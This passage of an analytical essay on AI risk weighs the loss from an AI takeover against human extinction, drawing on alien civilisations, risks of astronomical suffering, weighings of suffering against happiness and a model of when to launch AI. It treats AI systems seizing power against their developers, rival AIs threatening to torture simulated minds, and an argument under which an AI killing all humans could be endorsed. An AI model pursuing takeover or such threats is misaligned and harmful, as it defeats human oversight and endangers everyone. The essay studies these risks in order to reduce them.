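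Even if Davidson is right, an AI takeover should count for no less. If it destroys 90% of long-term value, that loss is still far above the 15% break-even point, whatever a human dictator would do. His argument could make building AI look worse, because the worked example leaves out people who use AI to seize power. If building AI added a 2% chance of an outcome like that, with 95% of long-term value lost, the expected loss with AI would rise by 1.9 percentage points, from 4.2% to 6.1%.

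### What the values of trained models can show

The behaviour of existing models provides some evidence about these questions. Davidson describes the models of early 2025 as nicer, more patient, more honest and more selfless than humans. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* gives a reason to think this behaviour could reflect their actual motivations. Models have to learn early in training what people mean by words such as "helpfulness" and "honesty", which makes these concepts more likely to shape their motivations. An AI could still understand the concepts without caring about them, but AI developers have an advantage over natural selection, which could not aim human motivations directly at spreading genes.

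This is a good reason to doubt that AI would almost certainly end up with goals as empty as making paperclips. It is much weaker evidence that the goals would preserve 85% of long-term value, since an AI could care about recognisably human things and still get several of MacAskill's factors badly wrong.

Models also behave well when they have little to gain from behaving badly. A reader who discussed experiments with bargaining games guessed that Anthropic's model Claude is probably more altruistic and cooperative than the median Western person, but noted that the models had nothing at stake and no use for money. An AI with real power would have options that were never available in training. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of replacing people with puppets, which developers could not have taught an AI to avoid. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* says this argument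 has some force but does not justify their confidence.

Training has also produced goals that nobody intended. In one well-known case, a system meant to identify tumours learned to identify rulers instead. Researchers could work out what had gone wrong because the task was simple, but they might not manage that with a far more capable system.

How the AI was trained also matters. Davidson warns that developers will increasingly train AI on automated tasks, such as writing software, that reward success regardless of kindness. An AI trained this way might care mostly about making steady progress, using resources well and solving hard problems. He thinks that with some training in honesty and kindness, it could still create a lot of value after a takeover, but might waste large parts of the future. He suggests that developers could reduce this problem by training AI in simulated companies, where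 it is sometimes judged on how it treats colleagues and customers.

Good behaviour in ordinary models is probably better evidence about the chance of a takeover than about its weight. If most AIs have good values, fewer of them should try to seize power, but the ones that do will be those whose training worked least well. In the worked example, lowering the chance of a takeover from 4% to 2% would reduce the expected loss with AI from 4.2% to 2.4%, which is still twice the expected loss without AI.

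The most useful evidence about the weight would come from AI systems that had tried to gain power against their developers' wishes, because researchers could investigate what they wanted the power for. Some doubt would remain, since an AI that humans can catch and study may want different things from one that could defeat them.

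## Extinction and AI takeover if alien civilisations exist

If misaligned AI created nothing of value, AI takeover could be worse for the long-term future than extinction, because it could prevent alien civilisations from using the space humanity might have settled. A pandemic that killed everyone would leave the surrounding galaxies empty, and an alien civilisation might settle them millions or billions of years later. An AI that had taken over the world would probably settle them itself and keep everyone else out.

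The EA Forum post *Alien colonization of Earth's impact* concludes that preventing takeover by rogue AI should get more priority relative to preventing disasters that would leave room for aliens to colonise. Like Soares, the post suggests that evolution might have given aliens some human values, such as fun and learning. This is weak evidence, as the post acknowledges, but the argument doesn't require aliens to be very similar to us.

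### What each outcome would leave

Let *a* be the share of humanity's potential space that others would reach if humans went extinct. Let *w* be the value of their use of it, as a fraction of the value of ours, and let *m* be the same fraction for misaligned AI. If empty space is worth nothing, extinction preserves *aw* of the value and takeover preserves *m*. Extinction is therefore better than takeover when

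*aw* > *m*

With *a* = 0.7, *w* = 0.5 and *m* = 0.1, extinction preserves 35% of the value and takeover preserves 10%. With *a* and *m* unchanged, takeover would be better only if the aliens' use of the space were worth less than about 14% of ours.

If extinction keeps its loss weight of 1, takeover's weight becomes (1 − *m*)/(1 − *aw*), or about 1.4 with these numbers. The possibility of aliens makes AI look worse in the worked example, because they could partly make up for the disasters that AI prevents. Suppose the 2% loss from nuclear war is the chance that survivors never rebuild, and that aliens would eventually settle the space then too. Without AI, the expected loss then falls from 1.2% to 0.78% of the value of humanity's full future, while with AI it falls only from 4.2% to 3.99%. The AI path is now better only if a takeover would destroy less than about 10% of long-term value, down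 from 15%.

The formula assumes that the AI expands into space and that humans never regain control. A commenter on the forum post pointed out that many AI catastrophes might still leave room for aliens. If half of all takeovers did, takeover would preserve 22.5% of the value on average. That narrows the gap between takeover and extinction but cannot reverse their ranking, because the extra value comes from the same aliens who would replace humanity after extinction.

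Human survivors could reverse an AI takeover. With these numbers, takeover would be better than extinction if survivors had more than about a 28% chance of regaining control and restoring humanity's full future.

### How much space other civilisations would reach

Nobody has seen signs of an alien civilisation, and there may be none within reach. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord found in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that uncertainty about the origin of life and intelligence leaves a large probability that we are nearly or completely alone. High estimates of *a* come from adding anthropic reasoning, which concerns what people should believe or do given that they exist.

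Lukas Finnveden (2019) illustrates this with an example in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*. There are about 10²² stars in the observable universe. If one star in 10¹⁰ produced a civilisation, about a trillion civilisations would exist, and one would almost certainly have reached the Milky Way by now. If the rate were one in 10²⁰, there would be about a hundred, and it would not be very surprising if none had arrived. If it were one in 10³⁰, we would almost certainly be alone.

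The empty sky rules out the highest rate but barely distinguishes between the other two. In a large enough universe, civilisations exactly like ours would exist somewhere at either rate, but there would be 10 billion times as many of them at a rate of one in 10²⁰. Under the self-indication assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly selected from all possible observers, which strongly favours the rate that produces more observers like them. Combined with the empty sky, this implies that civilisations are about as common as they can be without our having met one.

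Finnveden then simulated civilisations spreading through the universe at 80% of the speed of light, with each galaxy going to whoever arrives first. On average, civilisations from Earth would be first to only 5% of the space they could reach. If they did not settle that 5%, other civilisations would eventually settle 64% of it, and the rest would stay empty. Finnveden's summary rounds the 64% up to about 70%.

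The result changes surprisingly little with the assumptions. It falls to 49% if habitable planets and civilisations both tend to appear early, and rises to 81% if both appear late. In reply to a comment, Finnveden gave a wider range of about 30% to 95%, partly because travel between galaxies might be impossible.

The low 5% share has little effect on the choice between extinction and takeover, because an AI from Earth would presumably face the same limit as humans. But it means the AI would have many neighbours. With *w* at 50% and *m* at 10%, a conflict that destroyed about 1% of the value in the other 95% of reachable space would cancel out everything good the AI did with its own share.

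Maxime Riché (2025) gives a higher estimate of *a* in *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*. The estimate is based on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Cook, 2022), which simulates in more detail the slow and unlikely steps that lead to intelligent life. Riché found that only about 16% of humanity's resources would be lost if humanity never used them. This result comes from measuring areas on one of Cook's graphs, so the 84% is less precise than it looks.

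Other civilisations might also arrive after many stars had burned out. Riché guesses this would lower the estimate from 84% to 79%. The effect would be smaller if most usable energy came from sources that last longer than stars.

### How the estimates depend on decision theory

Finnveden and Riché can reach similar practical conclusions without the self-indication assumption by counting the choices of people's exact copies elsewhere in the universe. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out. If exact copies of you exist, your choice is also evidence about what they will choose. Causal decision theory counts only what your own action causes.

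Suppose you think we are probably alone, but that if civilisations were common, there would be a billion copies of you. In that case, a policy you all adopted would have effects in a billion places. If you want to maximise total value, you should choose mainly with that possibility in mind, even though you consider it unlikely. The 84% is therefore an average that gives more weight to universes where a person's choices affect more resources, not a forecast that aliens will settle 84% of our space.

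The table shows how much this matters, using Riché's comparison of the two models and assuming that *m* is 10%.

| Whose choices count, and which model | Share others would reach (*a*) | Value left after extinction if *w* is 50% | *w* needed for extinction and takeover to tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yours and your exact copies', Cook | 84% | 42% | 12% |
| Yours and your exact copies', Finnveden | 64% | 32% | 16% |
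| Only yours, Cook | At most 50% | At most 25% | At least 20% |
| Only yours, Finnveden | At most 1% | At most 0.5% | At least 1,000% |

In the last row, takeover is better unless aliens would use the space at least ten times as well as humans. The last two rows differ so much because the models start with different assumptions about how common life is. Those assumptions hardly matter once copies count, because the anthropic argument then outweighs them.

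Cook's results also depend on the moral theory. Someone who counts copies and cares about total well-being should act as if there were a 0.2% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. For someone who cares about average well-being, the figure is 89%. It is 85% on the self-sampling assumption, under which people reason as if they were randomly selected from the observers who actually exist, here those in civilisations at roughly our stage. The 85% falls to 59% with different starting assumptions, including that some planets stay habitable for at least 30 billion years.

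Riché argues that people who are unsure which decision theory is right should still act mostly on evidential decision theory, because it implies that their choices affect far more places. But by that reasoning, people would have to act on a theory they find very unlikely just because it implies higher stakes. Riché admits the argument is not fully rigorous. It seems more reasonable to treat *a* as very uncertain than to use 84% whenever evidential decision theory has some chance of being right.

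### Intelligence evolving again on Earth

Even if we are alone, another intelligent species could evolve on Earth and replace humanity. Riché notes that Earth should remain habitable for another one to two billion years, which is long enough for this to happen. This possibility does not depend on anthropic reasoning or on exact copies. If a pandemic killed only humans, most of the necessary evolutionary steps would already be complete, since complex animals with large brains would still exist.

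If *b* is the chance that another species from Earth would settle the space, and aliens would otherwise reach a share *a* of it, the total share that others would use is

*b* + (1 − *b*)*a*

A 20% chance of a successor on Earth raises an *a* of 1% to a total of about 21%. If the successor's use of the space were half as valuable as ours, extinction would preserve 10.4% of the value, slightly more than the 10% from takeover. The same 20% matters much less if aliens are common, since it would raise an *a* of 70% only to 76%.

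There is no good evidence for 20% or any other particular figure. Riché suggests that evolution may tend towards greater intelligence, but human intelligence may have needed an unusual combination of circumstances that would not occur again. The chance also depends on the cause of extinction. If a disaster killed all large animals, much more would have to evolve again, and an AI that used the whole planet for its own purposes would probably leave no chance of intelligent life evolving again.

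### Whether aliens would use space as well as humans

Riché calls the idea that other civilisations would take most of the space anyway the Civ-Saturation Hypothesis. The companion Civ-Similarity Hypothesis is that other spacefaring civilisations would create about as much value as humanity would with the same resources. If both were completely true, human extinction would reduce long-term value very little, while a takeover by AI with worthless goals would still be a near-total loss.

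The main argument for similarity is that we know very little about how a species' origins affect the value of its distant future. Riché thinks that, without evidence that humanity is unusual, we should expect it to be about average. *The Convergent Path to the Stars* adds that competition may make the founders of spacefaring civilisations more alike. They probably come from carbon-based life that needs water, on planets that stay habitable for billions of years. Their ancestors had to outcompete other species, and their societies had to be good at science and trade. Riché acknowledges that the essay does not review the arguments against similarity.

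Competition could easily produce similar abilities without similar values. Human societies with the same biology have disagreed about slavery, cruelty to animals and whose happiness matters. Finnveden points out that if there are no objective moral truths, people have a reason to expect better results from humans, who are more likely to share their values. Some of those values might be common among aliens, but it is hard to see why alien civilisations would create, on average, close to 100% of the value humans would.

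William MacAskill objected that the value of our future is not fixed. If people could make it much better or worse, he argued, it is arbitrary to say that aliens would match its current expected value rather than another value it could have. Riché replied that this matters little if the possible values differ by less than 1%, but that they could differ greatly for people who chose what the first superintelligence cares about. Another critic made the related point that people today can influence humanity's future but not an alien one.

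These are good reasons to think that extinction would be a serious loss even if aliens replaced us, but they do not affect whether extinction is better than takeover. Both *w* and *m* are fractions of the value humanity would achieve, so if people could make humanity's future twice as good, both would halve. In the original example, extinction would preserve 17.5% and takeover 5%.

Soares expects aliens to do better than misaligned AI, but he is more pessimistic about them than Riché is. He suspects that a future controlled by a random alien species would be orders of magnitude worse than one controlled by humans, even without superintelligence. He gives odds of about one to two or one to three that many advanced alien species are sentient, although he thinks unconscious aliens might still create something worthwhile.

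He also guesses that a third of technologically advanced alien species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI. This lowers *w*, because some of the space would go to the aliens' AI instead of the aliens. If the aliens' own use of the space is worth 50% and their AI's use is worth 10%, the average is about 37%. If *a* is 70%, extinction then preserves 26% of the value, which is still well above the 10% from takeover.

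But if *w* were 1%, as Soares's comparison might suggest, extinction would preserve only 0.7%. Extinction would still be better than a takeover by AI with worthless goals, but the two would have almost the same weight. This fits Soares's conclusion that humanity should not destroy itself in the hope that aliens do better.

Some people think leaving room for aliens could be worthwhile even if their values are very different from ours. A commenter on the forum post argued that our choosing not to take space from others is evidence that similar decision-makers elsewhere will not take it from civilisations we would like. Like the higher estimates of *a*, this argument relies on correlated choices, so it will not persuade anyone who rejects that reasoning.

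### Who can set the argument aside

For people who care only about how long humanity survives, a takeover that leaves human survivors is better than extinction, even if aliens would fill the galaxy with happy lives after humans died out. People who value human culture might also prefer takeover, because an AI trained on human writing could preserve some of that culture, while aliens would probably know nothing about it.

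Yudkowsky and Soares reject this focus on humanity but still oppose AI takeover in the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Someone who cares about the welfare of all minds should give weight to alien lives, but also to any good lives the AI creates. If Barnett is right that misaligned AI would use space about as well as humans, *m* is close to 100%, and extinction could be better than takeover only if aliens would use space considerably better than we would.

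The argument is also irrelevant on a strict person-affecting view, since aliens who settle empty galaxies in a billion years do not benefit people alive today. And if travel between stars is impossible, neither aliens nor AI can settle those galaxies, so the comparison depends mostly on what happens on Earth. A new intelligent species there could still be a reason to consider extinction less bad than a permanent takeover.

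For people who do count alien lives, the argument reduces the value of preventing extinction from causes other than AI. On Finnveden's 64% figure, preventing such an extinction is worth 36% as much as it would be in an otherwise empty universe if aliens are as good as humans, and 68% as much if they are half as good. If aliens would do as much harm as humans do good, it is instead worth 164% as much, because humanity would also keep them out of space they would otherwise occupy.

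## How suffering risks can reverse the ranking

Even if there are no aliens, a takeover could be worse than extinction if it caused so much suffering that an empty universe would be better. Such a future could have a weight far above 1.

In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue that a civilisation could survive in a condition worse than extinction, just as many people think a person can survive in a condition worse than death. They cite a survey of severely ill hospital patients, most of whom took this view of incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube or being unable to leave bed.

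Not every suffering risk is that bad overall. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor give the example of a future with 10²⁵ unhappy beings and 10³⁵ happy ones. That future would contain far more suffering than there has ever been on Earth, but also 10 billion happy beings for each unhappy one. Someone who gives happiness and suffering equal weight would prefer extinction only if the suffering outweighed the happiness over the whole future.

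### How vast suffering could come about

An AI could cause suffering without wanting to. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* calls such cases incidental, as opposed to deliberate harm. Animals probably evolved pain because it guides behaviour, and a superintelligence might build workers that feel pain for the same reason. Sotala and Gloor suggest that these workers might have few pleasures to offset the pain. On one psychological theory, negative emotions trigger specific responses such as fleeing, while positive emotions encourage play, which builds skills and friendships over time. An AI that gave its workers everything they needed for their jobs might have little use for play, or for the emotions that encourage it. An AI might also run detailed simulations of people or of evolution for research, and the simulated minds could suffer.

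How much suffering this would cause depends on what suffering requires. If very simple programs can suffer, an indifferent AI might create enormous numbers of them, but if suffering requires a particular kind of self-awareness, it might create few programs that suffer. As Shah pointed out, AI may have no use for anything like pain. An indifferent AI could also create happy workers by accident. Althaus and Gloor accept this, but think that more arrangements of matter would be very bad than very good, so accidents are more likely to be bad.

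Conflict could give powerful agents a reason to create suffering. If one AI cares about suffering and its rival does not, the rival could threaten to torture huge numbers of simulated minds unless it gets its way. Nobody has to carry out a threat that works, so most of the suffering would come from threats that fail. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, calls conflict perhaps the most prominent risk factor for astronomical suffering.

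People in control of advanced AI could also be cruel. The Romans watched gladiators die for entertainment, and many people today still want criminals to suffer. With better technology, a government could keep prisoners alive indefinitely to punish them, or players could hurt conscious characters in enormous simulated games. One reply is that people usually cause suffering out of laziness rather than cruelty. They keep animals in factory farms because it is the cheapest way to produce meat, and would presumably stop if another way were cheaper. Carl Shulman has also argued that if some people design minds for maximum pleasure and others for maximum suffering, even a slight tendency towards kindness could produce more pleasure than suffering overall.

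An AI that is almost aligned could pose a greater risk of suffering than one with alien goals. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips has little reason to fill the universe with minds, but one that values minds and misunderstands what is good for them might create vast numbers in terrible conditions. Some mistakes would be easy to miss. Sotala and Gloor note that an AI whose goals covered only human welfare could ignore suffering in its own worker programs. An AI whose goal was to create as much happiness as possible might use suffering workers to settle space sooner, because delay would mean fewer happy lives. Bostrom once estimated the loss at 10¹⁴ potential lives per second.

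Nobody has a well-supported estimate of how likely these outcomes are. Tobias Baumann of the Center for Reducing Suffering argues that their probability is not negligible, and Althaus and Gloor add that many unlikely possibilities can add up. Ten independent possibilities with a 0.3% chance each would total about 3%. But the real possibilities are not independent, and one could make a similar list of ways an indifferent AI might create happiness.

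### When a takeover is worse than extinction

Let extinction have a value of 0 and a future without a catastrophe a value of 1. Suppose that a takeover leads to a suffering outcome worth −*k* with probability *q*, and otherwise keeps a fraction *m* of the value. Its expected value is *m*(1 − *q*) − *qk*, so it is worse than extinction when

*qk* > *m*(1 − *q*)

If *m* is 10%, as in the worked example, and *q* is 2.5%, *k* has to be above 3.9, which means the suffering outcome would have to be almost four times as bad as a future without a catastrophe is good. The 2.5% is invented, like the other numbers in the example. The table shows how large *k* has to be under other assumptions.

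| Chance of a suffering outcome after a takeover | If the takeover otherwise keeps 1% of value | If it otherwise keeps 10% | If it otherwise keeps 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 100 | 500 |
| 1% | 1 | 9.9 | 49.5 |
| 2.5% | 0.39 | 3.9 | 19.5 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.9 | 4.5 |

If a takeover would otherwise preserve nothing, as Soares expects, any chance of a suffering outcome makes the takeover worse than extinction. Both *m* and *q* might be high for an almost aligned AI, so its better values would not necessarily make a takeover safer.

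If happiness and suffering count equally, it is fairly hard for *k* to reach 3.9. Suppose humans would devote 10% of their resources to minds designed to be happy. *k* would be 4 if an AI devoted 40% to minds designed to suffer just as intensely, but an AI would need an unusual motive for this. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, point out that minds built as tools would probably produce much less happiness or suffering than minds built for that purpose. If an AI used all its resources on workers that suffered a hundredth as much per unit of resources, *k* would be only 0.1. Takeover would then be worse than extinction only if the chance of that outcome were above 50%. But for someone who thinks suffering matters 100 times as much as equally intense happiness, *k* would be about 10, and a 1% chance would be enough to make takeover worse.

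If *q* is 2.5%, setting *k* to 10 in the worked example raises the weight of a takeover from 0.9 to 1.15 and the expected loss with AI from 4.2% to 5.2%. Setting *k* to 100 raises the loss to 14.2%. Building AI was already the worse choice on this measure, so these changes only increase its disadvantage.

Suffering risks can also favour AI, because human-run futures have them too. Sotala and Gloor stress that a superintelligence with good values could prevent suffering that arises from competition or cruelty. Suppose *k* is 10 and, without AI, 0.4% of the futures that escape war and extinction would turn into suffering outcomes. If AI removed this risk, the two paths would be about equally good. Although small, the risk applies to 89% of futures, whereas a takeover happens in only 4%. If AI instead added a 0.4% chance of a suffering outcome to the futures in which nothing else goes wrong,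 AI's disadvantage would double.

### When preventing extinction is itself a loss

If human-run futures are bad on average, extinction prevents more harm than good. Althaus and Gloor compare reducing extinction risk to buying lottery tickets. A few possible futures are wonderful, many mix happiness with serious suffering, and some are terrible. Buying the tickets is worthwhile only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering is higher than one's exchange rate, the amount of happiness one thinks is needed to make up for one unit of suffering.

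If extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally, they think the ratio is probably above one and plausibly quite a bit higher. But they think the million-to-one ratio some effective altruists suggested to them is far too optimistic, given how little anyone knows about the future.

The average future can also be much better than a typical one. Suppose that nine futures in ten contain 1 unit of happiness and 2 of suffering, while the tenth contains 1,000 of happiness and 10 of suffering. The ratio of expected happiness to expected suffering is about 36 to 1, even though most futures are bad. Someone should then want humanity to survive if their exchange rate is 10, but not if it is 50.

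As Greaves noted, extinction cannot serve as the benchmark for a total loss if humanity's future would be bad. We can still compare the two paths in the worked example if we give a human-run future a value of −1 and extinction a value of 0. Preventing war and extinction then counts against the AI path, because it makes a bad future more likely. The AI path is better only if a world run by misaligned AI would be less than 85% as bad as one run by humans. The threshold was the same in the original example, but there the AI path was better only if a takeover preserved more than 85% of the value of a good future.

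### How much more suffering might count

Whether either reversal happens depends heavily on how one weighs suffering against happiness. Suppose that a human-run future contains 102 units of happiness and 2 of suffering, while a future after a takeover contains 15 units of happiness and 5 of suffering. If both count equally, the takeover keeps 10% of the value, as in the worked example. Extinction has a value of 0 under any weighting.

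| View | Value of human-run future | Value after takeover | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric: happiness and suffering count equally | 100 | 10 | Human-run future, takeover, extinction |
| Suffering counts 10 times as much | 82 | −35 | Human-run future, extinction, takeover |
| Suffering counts 100 times as much | −98 | −485 | Extinction, human-run future, takeover |
| Lexical: no happiness can outweigh the worst suffering | Negative if anyone suffers that badly | Negative if anyone suffers that badly | Extinction first, if both futures contain such suffering |
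| Negative utilitarian: only suffering counts | −2 | −5 | Extinction, human-run future, takeover |

Takeover ranks below extinction when suffering counts more than 3 times as much as happiness, and for the human-run future the threshold is 51 times. On all the views with definite numbers, building AI is the worse choice in the worked example. This is true even for people who would welcome extinction, because a takeover creates more suffering than a human-run future. If a takeover led to only 1 unit of suffering, a negative utilitarian would favour building AI.

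Several ethical views support giving suffering extra weight. Prioritarians think it matters more to help people the worse off they are, and torture victims are about as badly off as anyone can be. A view found in Buddhism and Epicureanism holds that happiness is mainly the absence of suffering, so creating happy beings adds nothing if nobody needed relief. The procreation asymmetry, the view that we have reason to avoid creating miserable lives but no similar reason to create happy ones, also supports giving suffering more weight.

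Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child, seems to support the lexical view. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, doubts this. He thinks readers object mainly because the citizens are using the child. If the child lived in a distant country and people could save her only by destroying the city's happiness, he would not judge that they had to save her.

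But Mogensen also shows that the lexical view follows from two claims many people find plausible:

1. Some number of lives of constant agony would be worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
2. However many happy lives one adds to the world, adding enough lives that are only just not worth living along with them would make the world worse.

Claim 1 implies that a single life of agony is worse than any number of slightly bad lives. If one life of agony were no worse than a thousand slightly bad lives, then ten billion lives of agony would be no worse than ten trillion slightly bad ones, which contradicts claim 1. The same reasoning works for any other numbers. By claim 2, enough slightly bad lives would outweigh any group of happy ones. One life of agony is worse than all those slightly bad lives, so it must outweigh the happy lives too.

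The proof also assumes some principles for comparing populations, such as that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Mogensen does not say we should accept the conclusion. Someone could reject claim 1 and hold that enough slightly bad lives would be worse than ten billion lives of agony, or reject claim 2 and hold that some lives are good enough to justify any number of slightly bad ones. Both views are hard to believe, but it is at least as hard to believe that one terrible life could outweigh the happiness of whole galaxies.

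### The world-destruction objection

Philosophers have objected since the 1950s that negative utilitarianism would require someone to kill everyone painlessly if they could. This would prevent all future suffering, and on that theory nothing else matters.

Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, replies that ordinary utilitarianism has the same problem. It would also require killing everyone if the future would otherwise contain more suffering than happiness, or if the killer could replace everyone in a perfect paradise with slightly happier beings. The replacements could be conscious machines, so an ordinary utilitarian might have to approve of an AI that killed all humans and built a slightly happier civilisation.

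Utilitarians can reply that killing everyone would almost never have the best results in practice, or that people do more good by following ordinary moral rules than by calculating the effects of each act. Knutsson argues that negative utilitarians can attempt the same replies. If he is right, the objection is no reason to prefer ordinary utilitarianism to the negative kind, but it may be a reason to reject both, as many people would.

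Other defenders change the theory or limit what it applies to. In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) bases negative utilitarianism on needs instead of pleasure and pain, to avoid a duty to end all sentient life. Mogensen notes that the lexical view is only about which outcomes are better, so someone who accepts it could still think killing everyone would be wrong. Suffering might also have to be so extreme before nothing can outweigh it that nobody will ever experience it.

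There are also strong practical reasons against violence. An attempt to destroy the world would probably fail to kill everyone, and could leave a more brutal society that causes more suffering. It would also discredit everyone who works to reduce suffering. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of astronomical future suffering*, expects space settlement to increase suffering, but recommends making such a future better instead of opposing the people who want it. Althaus and Gloor similarly recommend cooperation, because people who want a large future and people who fear one both lose if nobody tries to make it go well. These reasons do not completely answer the original objection, because they leave open what a negative utilitarian should do if the attempt were certain to succeed.

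In his 2025 paper, Knutsson asks when it is acceptable to impose risks on others, rather than adding up happiness and suffering. Getting an injured person to hospital can justify driving fast and putting pedestrians at slightly more risk, but making someone's pleasure more intense cannot. He thinks creating a huge future for the sake of its happiness is more like the second case. The people who would suffer in a bad future are mostly not those who would be happy in a good one, and they cannot consent. He concludes that efforts to prevent extinction should generally use only measures that do not also increase the risk of vast suffering.

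Knutsson's argument is more convincing against deliberate attempts to settle the universe than against preventing a pandemic, which also saves billions of people who want to live. He counts those deaths as billions of personal disasters, but he does not count the loss of future happiness as a further harm. Building advanced AI would also impose a risk on people who have not agreed to it. Some of AI's benefits, such as curing disease, would relieve suffering, so his objection applies mainly to the part of the case for AI that depends on creating happy beings.

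### Whether preventing extinction does good on balance

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue in detail that reducing extinction risk has positive expected value on most views that judge acts by their effects on welfare. But simply projecting the present into space gives no clear answer. Their rough model gives a positive result if it weights each animal's welfare by its number of neurons, and a negative one if it uses the square root of that number, because the square root gives much more weight to small wild animals, which the model assumes suffer.

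The main argument for optimism is about what future people will want. If our successors think carefully about ethics, we would probably agree with many of their conclusions, because they will have more knowledge and time than we do. If their values drift instead, there are far more ways to care about something irrelevant to us than to want exactly what we would hate. Deliberate effort should therefore create much more happiness than suffering.

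Critics reply that much of the suffering people cause is not deliberate. Almost nobody wants farm animals to suffer, but they do because people want cheap meat. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge this problem, but reply that even a little concern for digital workers could prevent much of their suffering, and that happiness people create on purpose could outweigh suffering they cause by accident. This answer is reasonable if happiness and suffering count equally, but weaker if suffering counts much more. Critics also argue that a very good future may require many things to go right, as MacAskill's multiplied factors suggest, whereas intense pain is very bad on its own. A partly successful future could then contain little of value and a lot of suffering.

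People might later be able to judge that settling space would be a mistake and decide against it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this option adds little value, because anyone wise enough to stop for moral reasons would probably have settled space fairly well anyway. In most of the worst futures, the people or AIs in control would not stop. In their model, where the value of the future probably lies between −0.9 and 0.9, the option is worth only 0.07.

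They offer pessimists other reasons to want humanity to survive. One is that if aliens or another species replaced humans, we would probably like their values less than those of our descendants. For someone who thinks human settlement would be bad, survival is less bad than extinction only if the replacements would be more than 1/*p* times as bad as humans, where *p* is the share of the space humans would have settled that the replacements would take. That threshold is about 1.6 times with Finnveden's figure of 64% and ten times if *p* is 10%.

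Humans might also find and relieve suffering elsewhere in the universe. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that this relief could outweigh the suffering humans cause, assuming our descendants spend 40 times as much on goals we would endorse as on goals we would oppose. One critic thinks the ratio should be 10 to 1 at most, which would reverse the result for someone who mainly wants to reduce suffering. There is little evidence for either number, so this argument should not carry much weight.

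Finally, work to prevent extinction often prevents smaller catastrophes too. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that preventing those catastrophes has about half the long-term benefit of preventing extinction. Even so, they conclude that targeted work on extinction from causes other than AI looks roughly neutral on the views most sceptical of the value of human survival. Preventing extinction by misaligned AI still looks good on those views, because the AI would probably settle space itself. Their case is convincing for people who weigh happiness and suffering roughly equally, but calling the work "robustly positive", as they do, seems too strong for people who do not.

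### How a recoverable catastrophe could make later suffering more likely

Even someone who would not mourn humanity's extinction may have reason to prevent a war that people survive, because it could lead to an AI arms race. Tomasik fears this outcome in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise*, where he points out that war encourages governments to develop technology quickly, take risks and distrust their rivals. The United States built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, and Pakistan began its nuclear programme after losing a war to India in 1971. Governments racing to build AI would have less time to make sure it reflected many people's values, including a concern for suffering.

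Tomasik guesses that an AI race could make the future anywhere from 10% to 1,000% worse. A much smaller effect could still matter in the worked example. If a nuclear war created an extra 0.2% chance of a suffering outcome with a *k* of 10, the war's weight would rise from 2% to about 4.2%. The AI path would then be better if a takeover destroyed less than about 18% of long-term value, instead of 15%.

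A catastrophe might have some good effects. People who have suffered may care more about the suffering of others, and a shared danger might bring enemies together. In a 1954 experiment at a summer camp, two hostile groups of boys began to get along when they had to solve problems together. But wars also create lasting hatred, and Tomasik thinks a war is more likely to lead to another war than to teach people to cooperate.

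In a 2015 note, Tomasik wrote that he had become less confident that preventing catastrophes was good from a purely negative utilitarian point of view. Some catastrophes, especially engineered pandemics, seemed more likely than he had thought to kill everyone instead of just causing chaos. He therefore stopped supporting work on extinction risks other than AI. His argument also gives little reason to support shelters that help people recover from a disaster, because they keep humanity alive without preventing the conflict that makes its future worse. Still, he insists that people should never support catastrophes, even if they come to think the long-term effects would be good, because so many others care deeply about preventing them.

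## Combining the weights in a decision about when to build advanced AI

The worked example compares building advanced AI with never building it. Governments and companies could instead build it later. Waiting gives safety researchers more time but also leaves more time for wars, pandemics and other disasters to happen first.

### When waiting stops being worthwhile

In 2021, Damon Binder proposed a simple model of this choice. In it, humanity faces a constant yearly risk of extinction and can build superintelligence whenever it likes. If the system is aligned, the background risk ends and humanity achieves its full potential, but if it is misaligned, everyone dies. The best launch date is the one that gives humanity the highest chance of achieving its potential.

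Let *h* be the yearly background risk, *p* the chance that a launch fails, and *g* the rate at which safety work lowers *p*. Waiting another year costs *h*(1 − *p*), because a background disaster takes away a good outcome only if the launch would have succeeded. It also gains *gp*, the reduction in the launch risk. The two balance when

*p* = *h* / (*g* + *h*)

If the background risk is 0.1% a year and safety work lowers the launch risk by a tenth each year, humanity should wait until the launch risk has fallen to about 1% and then launch. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble. If safety work stopped making progress, humanity should launch however dangerous the AI was, because a constant background risk would eventually kill everyone anyway.

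A government that fears its own destruction might use a higher *h*. If it put the chance of being destroyed at 1% a year, it would launch once the risk from launching fell to about 9%. Binder worries that publishing a safety technique could therefore make the risk acceptable to such a government while it is still too high for humanity. But in the model, that government would eventually launch at 9% anyway, and the technique only makes it launch sooner. Publishing would do harm only if a longer wait would have led to something better, such as an agreement not to launch alone.

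### Adding loss weights

Binder treats every background disaster and every failed launch as extinction. The extension below is new here and is not part of his model. It gives background disasters a weight *B* and a failed launch a weight *A*. Each disaster destroys a fraction *B* of the remaining long-term value, so after *t* years the average share left is e^(−*hBt*). Launching then multiplies this by 1 − *Ap*. The result is highest when

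*p* = *hB* / (*A*(*g* + *hB*))

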